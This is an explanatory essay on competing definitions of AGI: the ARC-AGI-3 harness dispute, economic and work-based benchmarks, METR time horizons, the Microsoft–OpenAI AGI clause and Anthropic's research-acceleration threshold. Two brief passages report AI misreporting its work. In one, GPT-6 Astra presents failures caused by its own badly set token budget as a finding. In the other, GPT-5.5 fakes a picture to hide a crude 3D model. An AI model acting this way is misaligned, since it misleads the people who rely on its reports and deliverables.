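The cause of such failures is disputed. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that success on ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception rather than planning. Models usually receive thousands of numbers where people see a picture. The foundation replies that Opus 4.6 rose from zero to 97.1 percent on one game when researchers at Duke University gave it a better harness, even though the game's format stayed the same. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the harness let the model use code to process what it had seen, which may have made up for poor perception.

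### The dispute over the harness

By July 2026 the best score on the private games was still only 7.8 percent, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI blamed the test in its article *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

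OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the private reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that its own products ordinarily use these settings and that a test without them did not reflect how people use its models. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the new settings gave the model no hints about the games.

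In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on the private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The provider adapter is the harness that keeps the private reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
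| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With the effort set to "none", the model should have had little private reasoning to preserve, so compaction may explain much of the difference. The best adapter run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best standard run.

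With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median player on 96 percent of levels. But the best run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation had paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they attempted.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies through the same simple interface. It gives a model everything it needs to solve a game, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The adapter score measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it.

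Newer models have also scored higher with an adapter than without one. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with the adapter and 70.3 percent with the standard harness, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 percent with an adapter and 49.8 percent without.

### Which score belongs to the system?

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7 percent on that harness. TNW also objects that an assembled system scored the 99.9 percent, whereas OpenAI sells a model.

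That objection is only partly right, because any developer can turn on the same features. No score measures the model alone, because the standard harness also determines what a model can remember, and it disadvantages models that rely on keeping their reasoning.

The adapter score is the better measure of whether a machine learns as efficiently as people. The human players could remember what they were thinking one move earlier, so taking that ability away from the machine makes the comparison less fair, unless the test is meant to measure how well it takes notes. The standard score is more useful for comparing companies' models under equal conditions.

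A harness deserves more suspicion when it gives the model a strategy. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test its predictions and use it to plan. Sol, unchanged, scored 95.35 percent on the public games this way. They reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. The method may well be useful elsewhere, but part of the intelligence came from the people who designed it, and Chollet would count the result as skill gained through built-in knowledge.

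### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

The foundation did not count a saturated score as proof of AGI, even after Astra's result, when OpenAI was announcing the AGI era. Its main reason is the narrow scope of the games. Each has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, conditions that often don't hold in real life. The foundation's definition also covers any skill a human can acquire, including those that take years, such as speaking Japanese or running a restaurant, whereas the games take people about 20 minutes at most.

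ARC-AGI-3 also leaves Chollet's question about prior practice partly open. It measures a system's experience within each game but not the experience it had beforehand. The private games differ from the public ones, which makes direct practice harder, but a developer could still have trained a model on thousands of other puzzle games. Human players also bring a lifetime of experience, and nobody has a good way to measure that experience and a model's training on the same scale.

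Chollet's criterion for AGI does not include a date. In December 2024 he wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revived his earlier remark that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" because the industry had concentrated too heavily on language models. The remark estimates a delay but does not predict when AGI will arrive. Later evidence weakened it, since the model that beat his first set of puzzles was a language model with reasoning added. Chollet could reply that the reasoning was the new idea he had been calling for.

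### Is it fair to keep replacing the test?

The foundation is open about replacing each beaten version, though doing so looks like moving the goalposts. Its paper describes the gap between AI and human ability as "definitionally a moving target". It also announced the replacements in advance. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reported on launch day that the foundation planned a new version every year up to the fifth.

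This method is a sound way to find out what AI can't yet do, because each version tests a claim that could turn out to be false. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, for instance, the foundation expected that AI would need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. Astra's results disproved this within six months, and the foundation published them. Testing each game on ordinary people also stops designers from making the tasks harder until machines fail.

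The method is much weaker as a measure of the distance to AGI. The designers look for tasks that current AI fails, so scores on a new version start low however capable AI has become. The enormous gap suggested by a score below 1 percent in March 2026 had closed by September. How long each version stays difficult for AI may be more informative. That was five years for ARC-AGI-1 and less than two for ARC-AGI-2.

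The series is unfalsifiable in practice as a test of whether a system is AGI, because Chollet's stopping rule includes no procedure for deciding when it has been met. The foundation might run out of ideas for new tasks only because its designers lack imagination. The rule also needs a pass mark for "easy for regular humans", and success by two people in ten is a lenient one.

The rule could be made testable. For example, ten independent teams could each have six months to design tasks that at least eight in ten adults could learn within an hour. The rule would be met if the best AI systems matched those adults on every team's tasks at the first attempt. AI could then pass, and nobody could delay the verdict by promising a better test later.

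The next version may make the rule harder to apply. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test invention with tasks that require new ideas. If regular humans can solve these tasks, the series will still compare machines with regular humans. But if the tasks require originality that few people have, a system could fail them even though it does as well as almost everyone.

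## Can AGI be defined by the work it can do?

Economic definitions of AGI are based on work that employers and customers pay for, which rarely includes playing games like those in ARC-AGI-3. They appeal to people who care less about how a machine learns than about what will happen to jobs, wages and profits once it can do what workers do.

### Three economic tests

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". To meet this definition, AI would have to work largely without supervision and outperform people, rather than match them, at more than half of all economically valuable work. The charter includes no procedure for checking any of this.

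The word "most" is especially hard to define. Suppose an economy has ten occupations and AI outperforms people in six of them. If those six employ 40 percent of workers and pay 55 percent of all wages, AI meets the definition when "most" is measured by number of occupations or by wages, but not when it is measured by number of workers.

The plural "systems" also leaves open whether one system must do all this work or thousands of specialised programs could share it. If they could, the definition could be met without any system being general. The AGI Society avoided this problem when it assessed GPT-6 Astra by not crediting Astra with a mathematical result that a different OpenAI model had produced.

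OpenAI has also described AGI in *Our vision for the future of AGI* as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which concerns mental ability rather than work. A system could be smarter than people and still be unable to do most jobs because it has no hands.

Nils Nilsson, an early leader in AI research, proposed the employment test in 2005. To pass it, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Nilsson suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. The test is easier than the charter's standard because machines don't have to outperform people. Nilsson's goal was a general system that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate machine for each one.

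The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. A system without a body could not do the last two. The test still needs a rule for choosing jobs and someone to decide whether the work is acceptable, but employers already make that decision about new recruits. Testers could draw 50 jobs at random from an official list and give the machine the same training and trial period as a person.

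Mustafa Suleyman's test has the clearest result of the three. In 2023 Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, told Bloomberg that it was unclear whether Turing's test was a meaningful milestone, partly because it doesn't show whether a system can plan (Fortune, 2023). His "modern Turing test" gives an AI system $100,000, and the system passes if it turns the money into $1 million within a few months. Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* quotes a description of the steps, which include researching an opportunity in online retail, designing a product and finding a manufacturer.

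Suleyman proposed this as a test for what he calls "artificial capable intelligence", a stage before AGI at which programs can set goals and complete complex tasks with little human help. In a column quoted in Information Age's *A new Turing Test should see if AI can make money*, he wrote that he wanted to know whether a machine could make "a meaningful impact in the world", not whether it was intelligent. When he repeated the challenge in January 2026, he specified that the system must make the money legally (Agarwal, 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*). This condition rules out fraud, which might otherwise be the quickest way to pass.

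A bank balance is easy to check but can be misleading. Hackaday's *The Turing Test is Dead, Long Live the Turing Test* (2023) objected that most people would fail Suleyman's test too, and suggested that a spreadsheet script that studied mutual funds might pass. The test's time limit of a few months makes that very unlikely, because an investment growing 7 percent a year takes about 34 years to increase tenfold.

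Luck is a bigger problem, because a system that stakes everything on a fair bet with a one in ten chance of a tenfold return passes one time in ten. A developer who ran a thousand copies could expect about a hundred successes and might publicise only those. A better test would replace "a few months" with an exact deadline, fix the number of attempts in advance and count all of them. The reported agreement that tied AGI to $100 billion in profit also measured ability by money, on a much larger scale.

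### How researchers measure work

Several benchmarks now use real work instead of exam questions. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

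The score is the share of comparisons in which the experts prefer the AI's work or consider the two equally good. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6 percent. OpenAI later reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 and 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5. Because a tie counts in the AI's favour, a score of 50 percent doesn't mean the AI and the professionals are equal. An AI would score 50 percent if experts preferred its work in 35 percent of comparisons, preferred the professional's in 50 percent and called the other 15 percent ties.

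Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that complex benchmarks such as GDPval are a flawed way to anticipate when AI will be able to do people's jobs. Existing benchmarks also cover few jobs. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* examined 29 benchmarks and found that they covered only 208 of 923 US occupations and 924 of 18,797 tasks. They covered 29 of the 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor sells data and tests to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but the gaps are large enough that no existing benchmark could show whether AI outperforms people at most work.

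The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI systems on complete freelance projects. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects cover 23 fields and are worth more than $144,000 in total. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different stone. Another supplied a voiceover and asked for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

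Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best rate was 2.5 percent when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent. With 240 projects, the margin of error for Fable 5 is about five percentage points.

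The researchers also improved the harness, so better models explain only part of this rise. The newer models could operate graphical programs, and a second AI agent criticised their work until it approved it or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others had $50, because Fable 5 costs more to run.

The research organisation Epoch AI tried something similar with its own staff's work. In the October 2026 version, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new recruit would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

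Epoch graded the results against a list of requirements it would expect an employee to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of them on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this does not put AI 65 percent of the way to automating the work, because the requirements models meet may be the easier ones. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

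Results for newer models came out in November, when Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. The test is small and covers one unusual employer. It is also stricter than ordinary office work in one respect, since employees can usually ask questions and revise a first draft.

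| Test | Unit of work | What the score counts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | One well-specified task | Comparisons in which the AI's work is at least as good | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| Remote Labor Index | A complete freelance project | Projects on which the AI's work is at least as good | 15.8% (Fable 5) |
| Epoch's staff work, average | One task from a research organisation | Share of the employee standard met | 82% (Fable 5.2) |
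| Epoch's staff work, tasks passed | The same | Tasks that fully meet the standard | 0% (Fable 5.2) |

### Why do the scores differ so much?

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 percent on GDPval and 6.3 percent on the RLI, so testing different models does not explain the gap between the two.

Partial credit explains the difference between the two Epoch scores. A report that meets nine of ten requirements looks 90 percent finished, but nobody can publish it if the unmet requirement is that the main figure be correct. A system with an 82 percent chance of meeting each of a project's ten requirements, independently of the others, would finish only 14 percent of such projects.

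One likely cause of the gap between GDPval and the RLI is how much of the work someone has done before the AI starts. GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files. In a whole project, the worker also has to decide what the steps are and notice when one has gone wrong. Partial credit cannot explain the gap, since both judge finished work against a professional's.

Hong and colleagues describe one such failure. GPT-6 Astra was running a small experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. If the task had been only to analyse finished results, somebody else would have chosen the budget.

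The two benchmarks also contain different kinds of work. Much of GDPval consists of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which suit language models. The RLI includes many projects in 3D modelling, architecture, video and audio, where the AI has to operate professional software and judge how the result looks or sounds. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen.

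That fake also shows why human judges are still necessary. An AI judge that can't use 3D software properly won't open the 3D model and discover that the picture is fake. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on older AI models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9 percent, nearly three times the human judges' figure, and its rate for Opus 4.8 was more than double theirs. It still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order.

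Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes. Researchers could find out by dividing the RLI's projects into separate tasks, supplying the files and instructions for each, and testing the same models on the whole projects and the separate tasks. The difficulty would lie mainly in managing the project if the models did much better on the separate tasks, and in the kind of work if they still failed.

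### Task length as a scale

Another measure of progress from small tasks to whole projects is how long the work takes people. In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed the term "*t*-AGI" for a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who are given time *t* to do them. A one-minute AGI could answer questions about a short text better than most experts given one minute. A one-hour AGI could do the same for exams and short articles, and a one-month AGI for projects such as building a large piece of software, with the experts given an hour and a month respectively.

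Ngo's scale replaces the single threshold for AGI with a range of times, which gives the levels a familiar unit. It is also very demanding, since a system that beats experts at one-day programming tasks but not at one-day negotiations, designs and investigations isn't a one-day AGI. Testing a system properly would require a broad set of tasks at every length and experts to do all of them, and nobody has assembled such a set.

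METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures something narrower. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times people on many of them and estimates the rest, has the model attempt each task several times, and fits a curve to the results:

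*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

*P* is the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* determines how quickly *P* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *P* is one half. METR chooses the values of *h* and *b* that make the model's successes and failures most likely.

If the best fit has a horizon of four hours and a *b* of 0.7, the model has an 80 percent chance of success on a one-hour task, 50 percent on a four-hour task and 20 percent on a 16-hour task. A manager who needs work to be right four times in five should therefore trust it only with tasks of up to about an hour. The horizon does not measure how long the model runs, and the model may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

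METR estimated in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. It tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview the following month and reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Much stronger models have appeared since.

The intervals are so wide because METR was running out of long tasks. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest ones, the point where its success rate falls to half lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on extending the curve. Suppose the longest tasks are 20 tasks of 16 hours each, a model solves 15 of them, and *b* is again 0.7. If the curve runs through that 75 percent success rate, the horizon is about 47 hours. Solving two more tasks would raise it to 89 hours, and solving two fewer would lower it to 30. In a real fit, *b*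 is uncertain too, which widens the interval further. METR can then report only a lower bound until it builds longer tasks, and a task that takes an expert a month is expensive to build and to time.

The method also assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. This works well for software, but the Center for AI Safety found that it fails on the RLI, where models succeed about as often on long projects as on short ones. There is therefore no meaningful project length at which their success rate falls to 50 percent. Models do some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but fail at some things a professional does quickly, such as writing down the notes of a piece of music or testing a video game as it runs.

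A METR horizon of 16 hours is very different from Ngo's 16-hour AGI, which must beat most experts at most cognitive tasks. A system reaches the METR horizon by completing half the tasks of that length in a few technical fields. For work in general, task length is a poor substitute for a list of what the system can do.

### The moving basket

A definition based on economic value has a further problem, because AI changes the value of the work it does. Suppose all the work in an economy is worth 100 units, and AI outperforms people at tasks worth 60. That is most of the work by value, so AI meets that part of the charter's definition. Companies then adopt it, and competition cuts the price of those tasks by 90 percent, to 6 units. The other tasks are still worth 40, so the tasks at which AI outperforms people now make up 6 of the 46 units, or 13 percent. AI no longer meets the definition, although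 it can do everything it could before.

The result also depends on how much more of the cheap work people buy.

| Prices and quantities | Tasks AI can do | Other tasks | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| New prices, same amount of work | 6 | 40 | 13% |
| New prices, twice as much of the cheap work | 12 | 40 | 23% |
| New prices, ten times as much of the cheap work | 60 | 40 | 60% |

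AI's share stays above half only if people buy at least 6.7 times as much of the work that became cheap. That might happen with software, since many organisations want programs they can't afford. It is much less likely with tax returns, because most people need only one a year.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. The price of the finished work may fall more slowly if people still have to check it. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's study with Upwork, found that the mix of freelance services in demand changed as AI use grew, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work.

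The charter doesn't specify whether "most economically valuable work" should be measured at prices from before AI or after it. Current prices show how much AI matters to the economy now, but using them can make the definition harder to meet each time AI succeeds at more work. In the extreme case, AI could do nearly everything and still not count as AGI because people spent most of their money on the few services humans still provided.

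Old prices avoid this problem, but they can't be too old. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms, and modern machinery such as combine harvesters could do most of that work without being close to general intelligence. A definition based on a very old basket would also leave out every job invented since.

The best solution is to fix the list of tasks and their prices at a named date shortly before the test, basing the prices on what it costs at that date to have people do the work. Testers could update the list every few years and report results for both the old and new versions, much as statisticians update the basket of goods used to measure inflation. A system that passed would then keep its pass if prices later fell, and the test would still take in new kinds of work.

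Benchmark designers also have to choose which work to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for selecting fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance. They deliberately leave out government and real estate. This selection is reasonable for comparing leading models, but not for testing a claim about most work, because it excludes fields where AI may be weak or too expensive to use.

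### What each kind of definition leaves out

Economic definitions can confuse what a system can do with what it is worth paying it to do. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. Whether robots "outperform" people therefore depends heavily on whether price counts as part of performance. Cognitive definitions mostly ignore price, so a system can meet one long before anyone finds it worthwhile to use.

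Physical work also limits how close a system without a body could come to meeting the charter's definition. The physical tasks that robots can do take up 34 percent of working hours. If these tasks make up three-quarters of the time spent on physical work, then physical work accounts for about 45 percent of all hours and other work for about 55 percent. A system without a body would have to outperform people at more than nine-tenths of the other work to reach half of all working hours. Half would be easier to reach if work were measured by wages, because the workers whose jobs robots can do tend to earn less. The cognitive definitions don't require this calculation because they leave out physical skills.

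Income is a poor guide to generality because narrow products can be very profitable. A program that only set airline fares might earn far more than a general assistant that people used for free. Nilsson's requirement that people be able to teach a single system many different jobs deals with this problem better than Suleyman's test.

A job is also more than a list of tasks. A receptionist answers calls and books appointments, but also notices when a visitor is upset, remembers which clients dislike each other and takes responsibility when two meetings clash. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this chart-making, which saves time but doesn't replace anyone's whole job.

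Automation can also happen without a machine doing what the worker did. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the Winograd schemas, points out that a new technology often transforms the whole process. Online booking, for example, replaced much of the work of travel agents by letting customers search for flights themselves. Davis concludes that measuring AI's human-level abilities may be irrelevant to predicting its usefulness. This is a serious objection to using cognitive scores to forecast job losses. It applies equally to a test like GDPval, in which the AI has to produce the same document as the professional.

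Economic measures also miss valuable unpaid activities. Cooking dinner is paid work in a restaurant but not at home, though it takes similar skills. The same is true of caring for a parent or settling an argument between friends. People may also pay for a human being rather than an ability. If concertgoers want to see a person play the piano, a machine that plays better may not do the job better.

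### Which kind is better?

The best argument for an economic definition is that real work is a hard test to pass by accident. It combines many abilities, includes problems that psychologists didn't think to put in their tests, and is judged by someone who loses money if the result is bad. A system that could hold down a random selection of jobs for a year would have shown more than a system with perfect scores on ten mental abilities. The definition also doesn't assume that a machine's mind has the same parts as a person's. The low scores on whole projects support this argument because they revealed weaknesses that strong results on separate tasks had hidden.

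The best argument for a cognitive definition is that a system's intelligence should not depend on wages, laws or fashion. If a government banned AI from practising medicine, AI systems would still be just as able to diagnose illness. Separate tests of memory, learning and reasoning can also show why a system fails at work, whereas a developer whose system produces a rejected animation learns only that something was wrong. Dan Hendrycks led the definition that scores mental abilities out of 100 and also helped create the RLI.

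Economic measures are more useful to employers, investors and governments planning for unemployment. These groups need to know what AI can do at a price someone will pay, so they should look at completed projects, costs and actual use. The charter's single threshold is less helpful to them, since a government would want to know about a large fall in demand for clerical work long before AI outperformed people at most work.

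Cognitive measures are more useful than economic ones to researchers who want to find out what a system lacks, and to people responsible for safety. A developer can test a system's memory or planning before selling it, or without ever selling it. A model that is too expensive for ordinary customers, or that its developer keeps for internal use, might be able to plan a cyberattack while having almost no effect on the labour market, so waiting for economic evidence would be a mistake.

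## Who decides when money, law or safety rules depend on the answer?

Researchers can each use their own definition of AGI, but the parties to a contract need to share one, and so do a regulator and the companies it oversees. Someone then has to decide whether a system meets that definition, and whoever decides often has a stake in the answer.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI planned to cover its computing costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies". VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licences would not cover a system that qualified. The board was to judge this by the wording of OpenAI's charter, which includes no test for AGI.

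OpenAI could therefore decide on its own to end Microsoft's rights to AGI, which might be the most valuable thing OpenAI ever builds. *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* (Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati) describes this as the only risk to Microsoft's access, which otherwise ran until 2030. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by October 2025 and reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI could use that fear in negotiations without declaring AGI.

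A 2023 agreement reportedly added a profit threshold to the definition of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information that AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says this was added to the requirement that AI outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the threshold mainly protected Microsoft.

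The $100 billion threshold was less precise than it looked. Accountants can check whether a company has made $100 billion, but the reported wording required that its systems be able to make it. OpenAI could have argued that a new model would earn that much over ten years, and Microsoft could have disputed the sales forecast. The figure was also based on the maximum return negotiated for early investors, which had nothing to do with intelligence. If they had negotiated half as much, the financial threshold for AGI would have been $50 billion.

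In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it and Microsoft had agreed to have an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI. Much less would now depend on that decision. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. It would lose its exclusive rights when AGI arrived, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

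A panel was better than a company judging itself, but *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (Edwards, 2025) reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had not disclosed its members or criteria. OpenAI still controlled the timing, because the panel would verify a declaration only after OpenAI made it. The change owed a lot to bargaining power. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure itself as a for-profit company and could have lost as much as $10 billion if it did not finish by the end of the year.

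On 27 February 2026 the companies stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. Exactly two months later they announced new terms that do not mention AGI. Microsoft (2026) lists the main ones, and OpenAI published the same list:

- Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress".
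- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

Willison interprets the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* also describes the phrase as an apparent reference to the clause. That is the most natural reading. Unpublished parts of the contract could still mention AGI, but none of the announced rights or payments depends on it.

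The companies solved their problem by replacing AGI with dates and a cap, which both sides can check. The change came in time to spare them a serious dispute. When OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that AGI was here, the remark did not affect the announced terms. Before April, a formal declaration that AGI had arrived would have sent the question to the panel.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

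OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic all have safety frameworks with a similar structure to the old clause. A company names an ability that would make a model more dangerous, tests for it, and commits to particular safeguards if the model has it. For example, a company might promise stronger protection against theft for any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The thresholds usually concern specific abilities because a model can be dangerous without being generally intelligent.

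Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework of this kind. Anthropic published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. One threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. This threshold matters because faster research produces better AI, which could speed up research again and leave less time to find and fix safety problems.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that there are two ways to meet this threshold. The first is a single model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second concerns the pace of progress across models, and has three conditions:

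- Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two.
- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering explains a substantial part of the increase, rather than extra staff or computing power.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress if it continues.

Anthropic compares the pace of progress with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Doubling the pace is harder than doubling each researcher's output, because a team that writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for a large training run to finish.

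The words "or expect" make the threshold more useful as a warning, because benchmark scores show that research has sped up only after it has produced a model. They also make the threshold harder to check, because disputing a forecast requires knowing what it assumes, while anyone with the scores can dispute a claim about past progress.

In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read both versions, calculated that one set of private figures implied a factor of 1.97.

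The public statement was defensible as a central estimate, but it did not show how close the result was to the threshold. Nobody can measure the pace of research accurately enough to tell 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

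Anthropic's next statements were in its filings to sell shares to the public. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models.

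A day earlier, Anthropic had said in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the direction of the company's research.

### Could an outsider have reached the verdict?

METR came closer than any other outsider. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

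METR compared the growth rate of Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 until then. The scores came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

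An estimate this uncertain cannot show whether Anthropic had passed a factor of two. The condition about the cause was easier to meet. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, and even half that share might reasonably count as substantial. But METR based this guess on private evidence, since public scores cannot separate AI's contribution from that of better ideas or more chips.

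The forecasts are the biggest obstacle to an outside check. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Zinner, the withheld material included forecasts of how future models would score. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. An outsider could have shown that the threshold was close, but could not have reached or checked the verdict Anthropic announced.

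Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other AI developers. This concern is serious, because faster competitors could worsen the danger that the threshold is supposed to address. But it grows stronger as progress accelerates, so the public will tend to see the least information when the verdict matters most. METR had the right to disclose that it had accepted redactions, which helps readers judge how much is missing but doesn't let them repeat the analysis.

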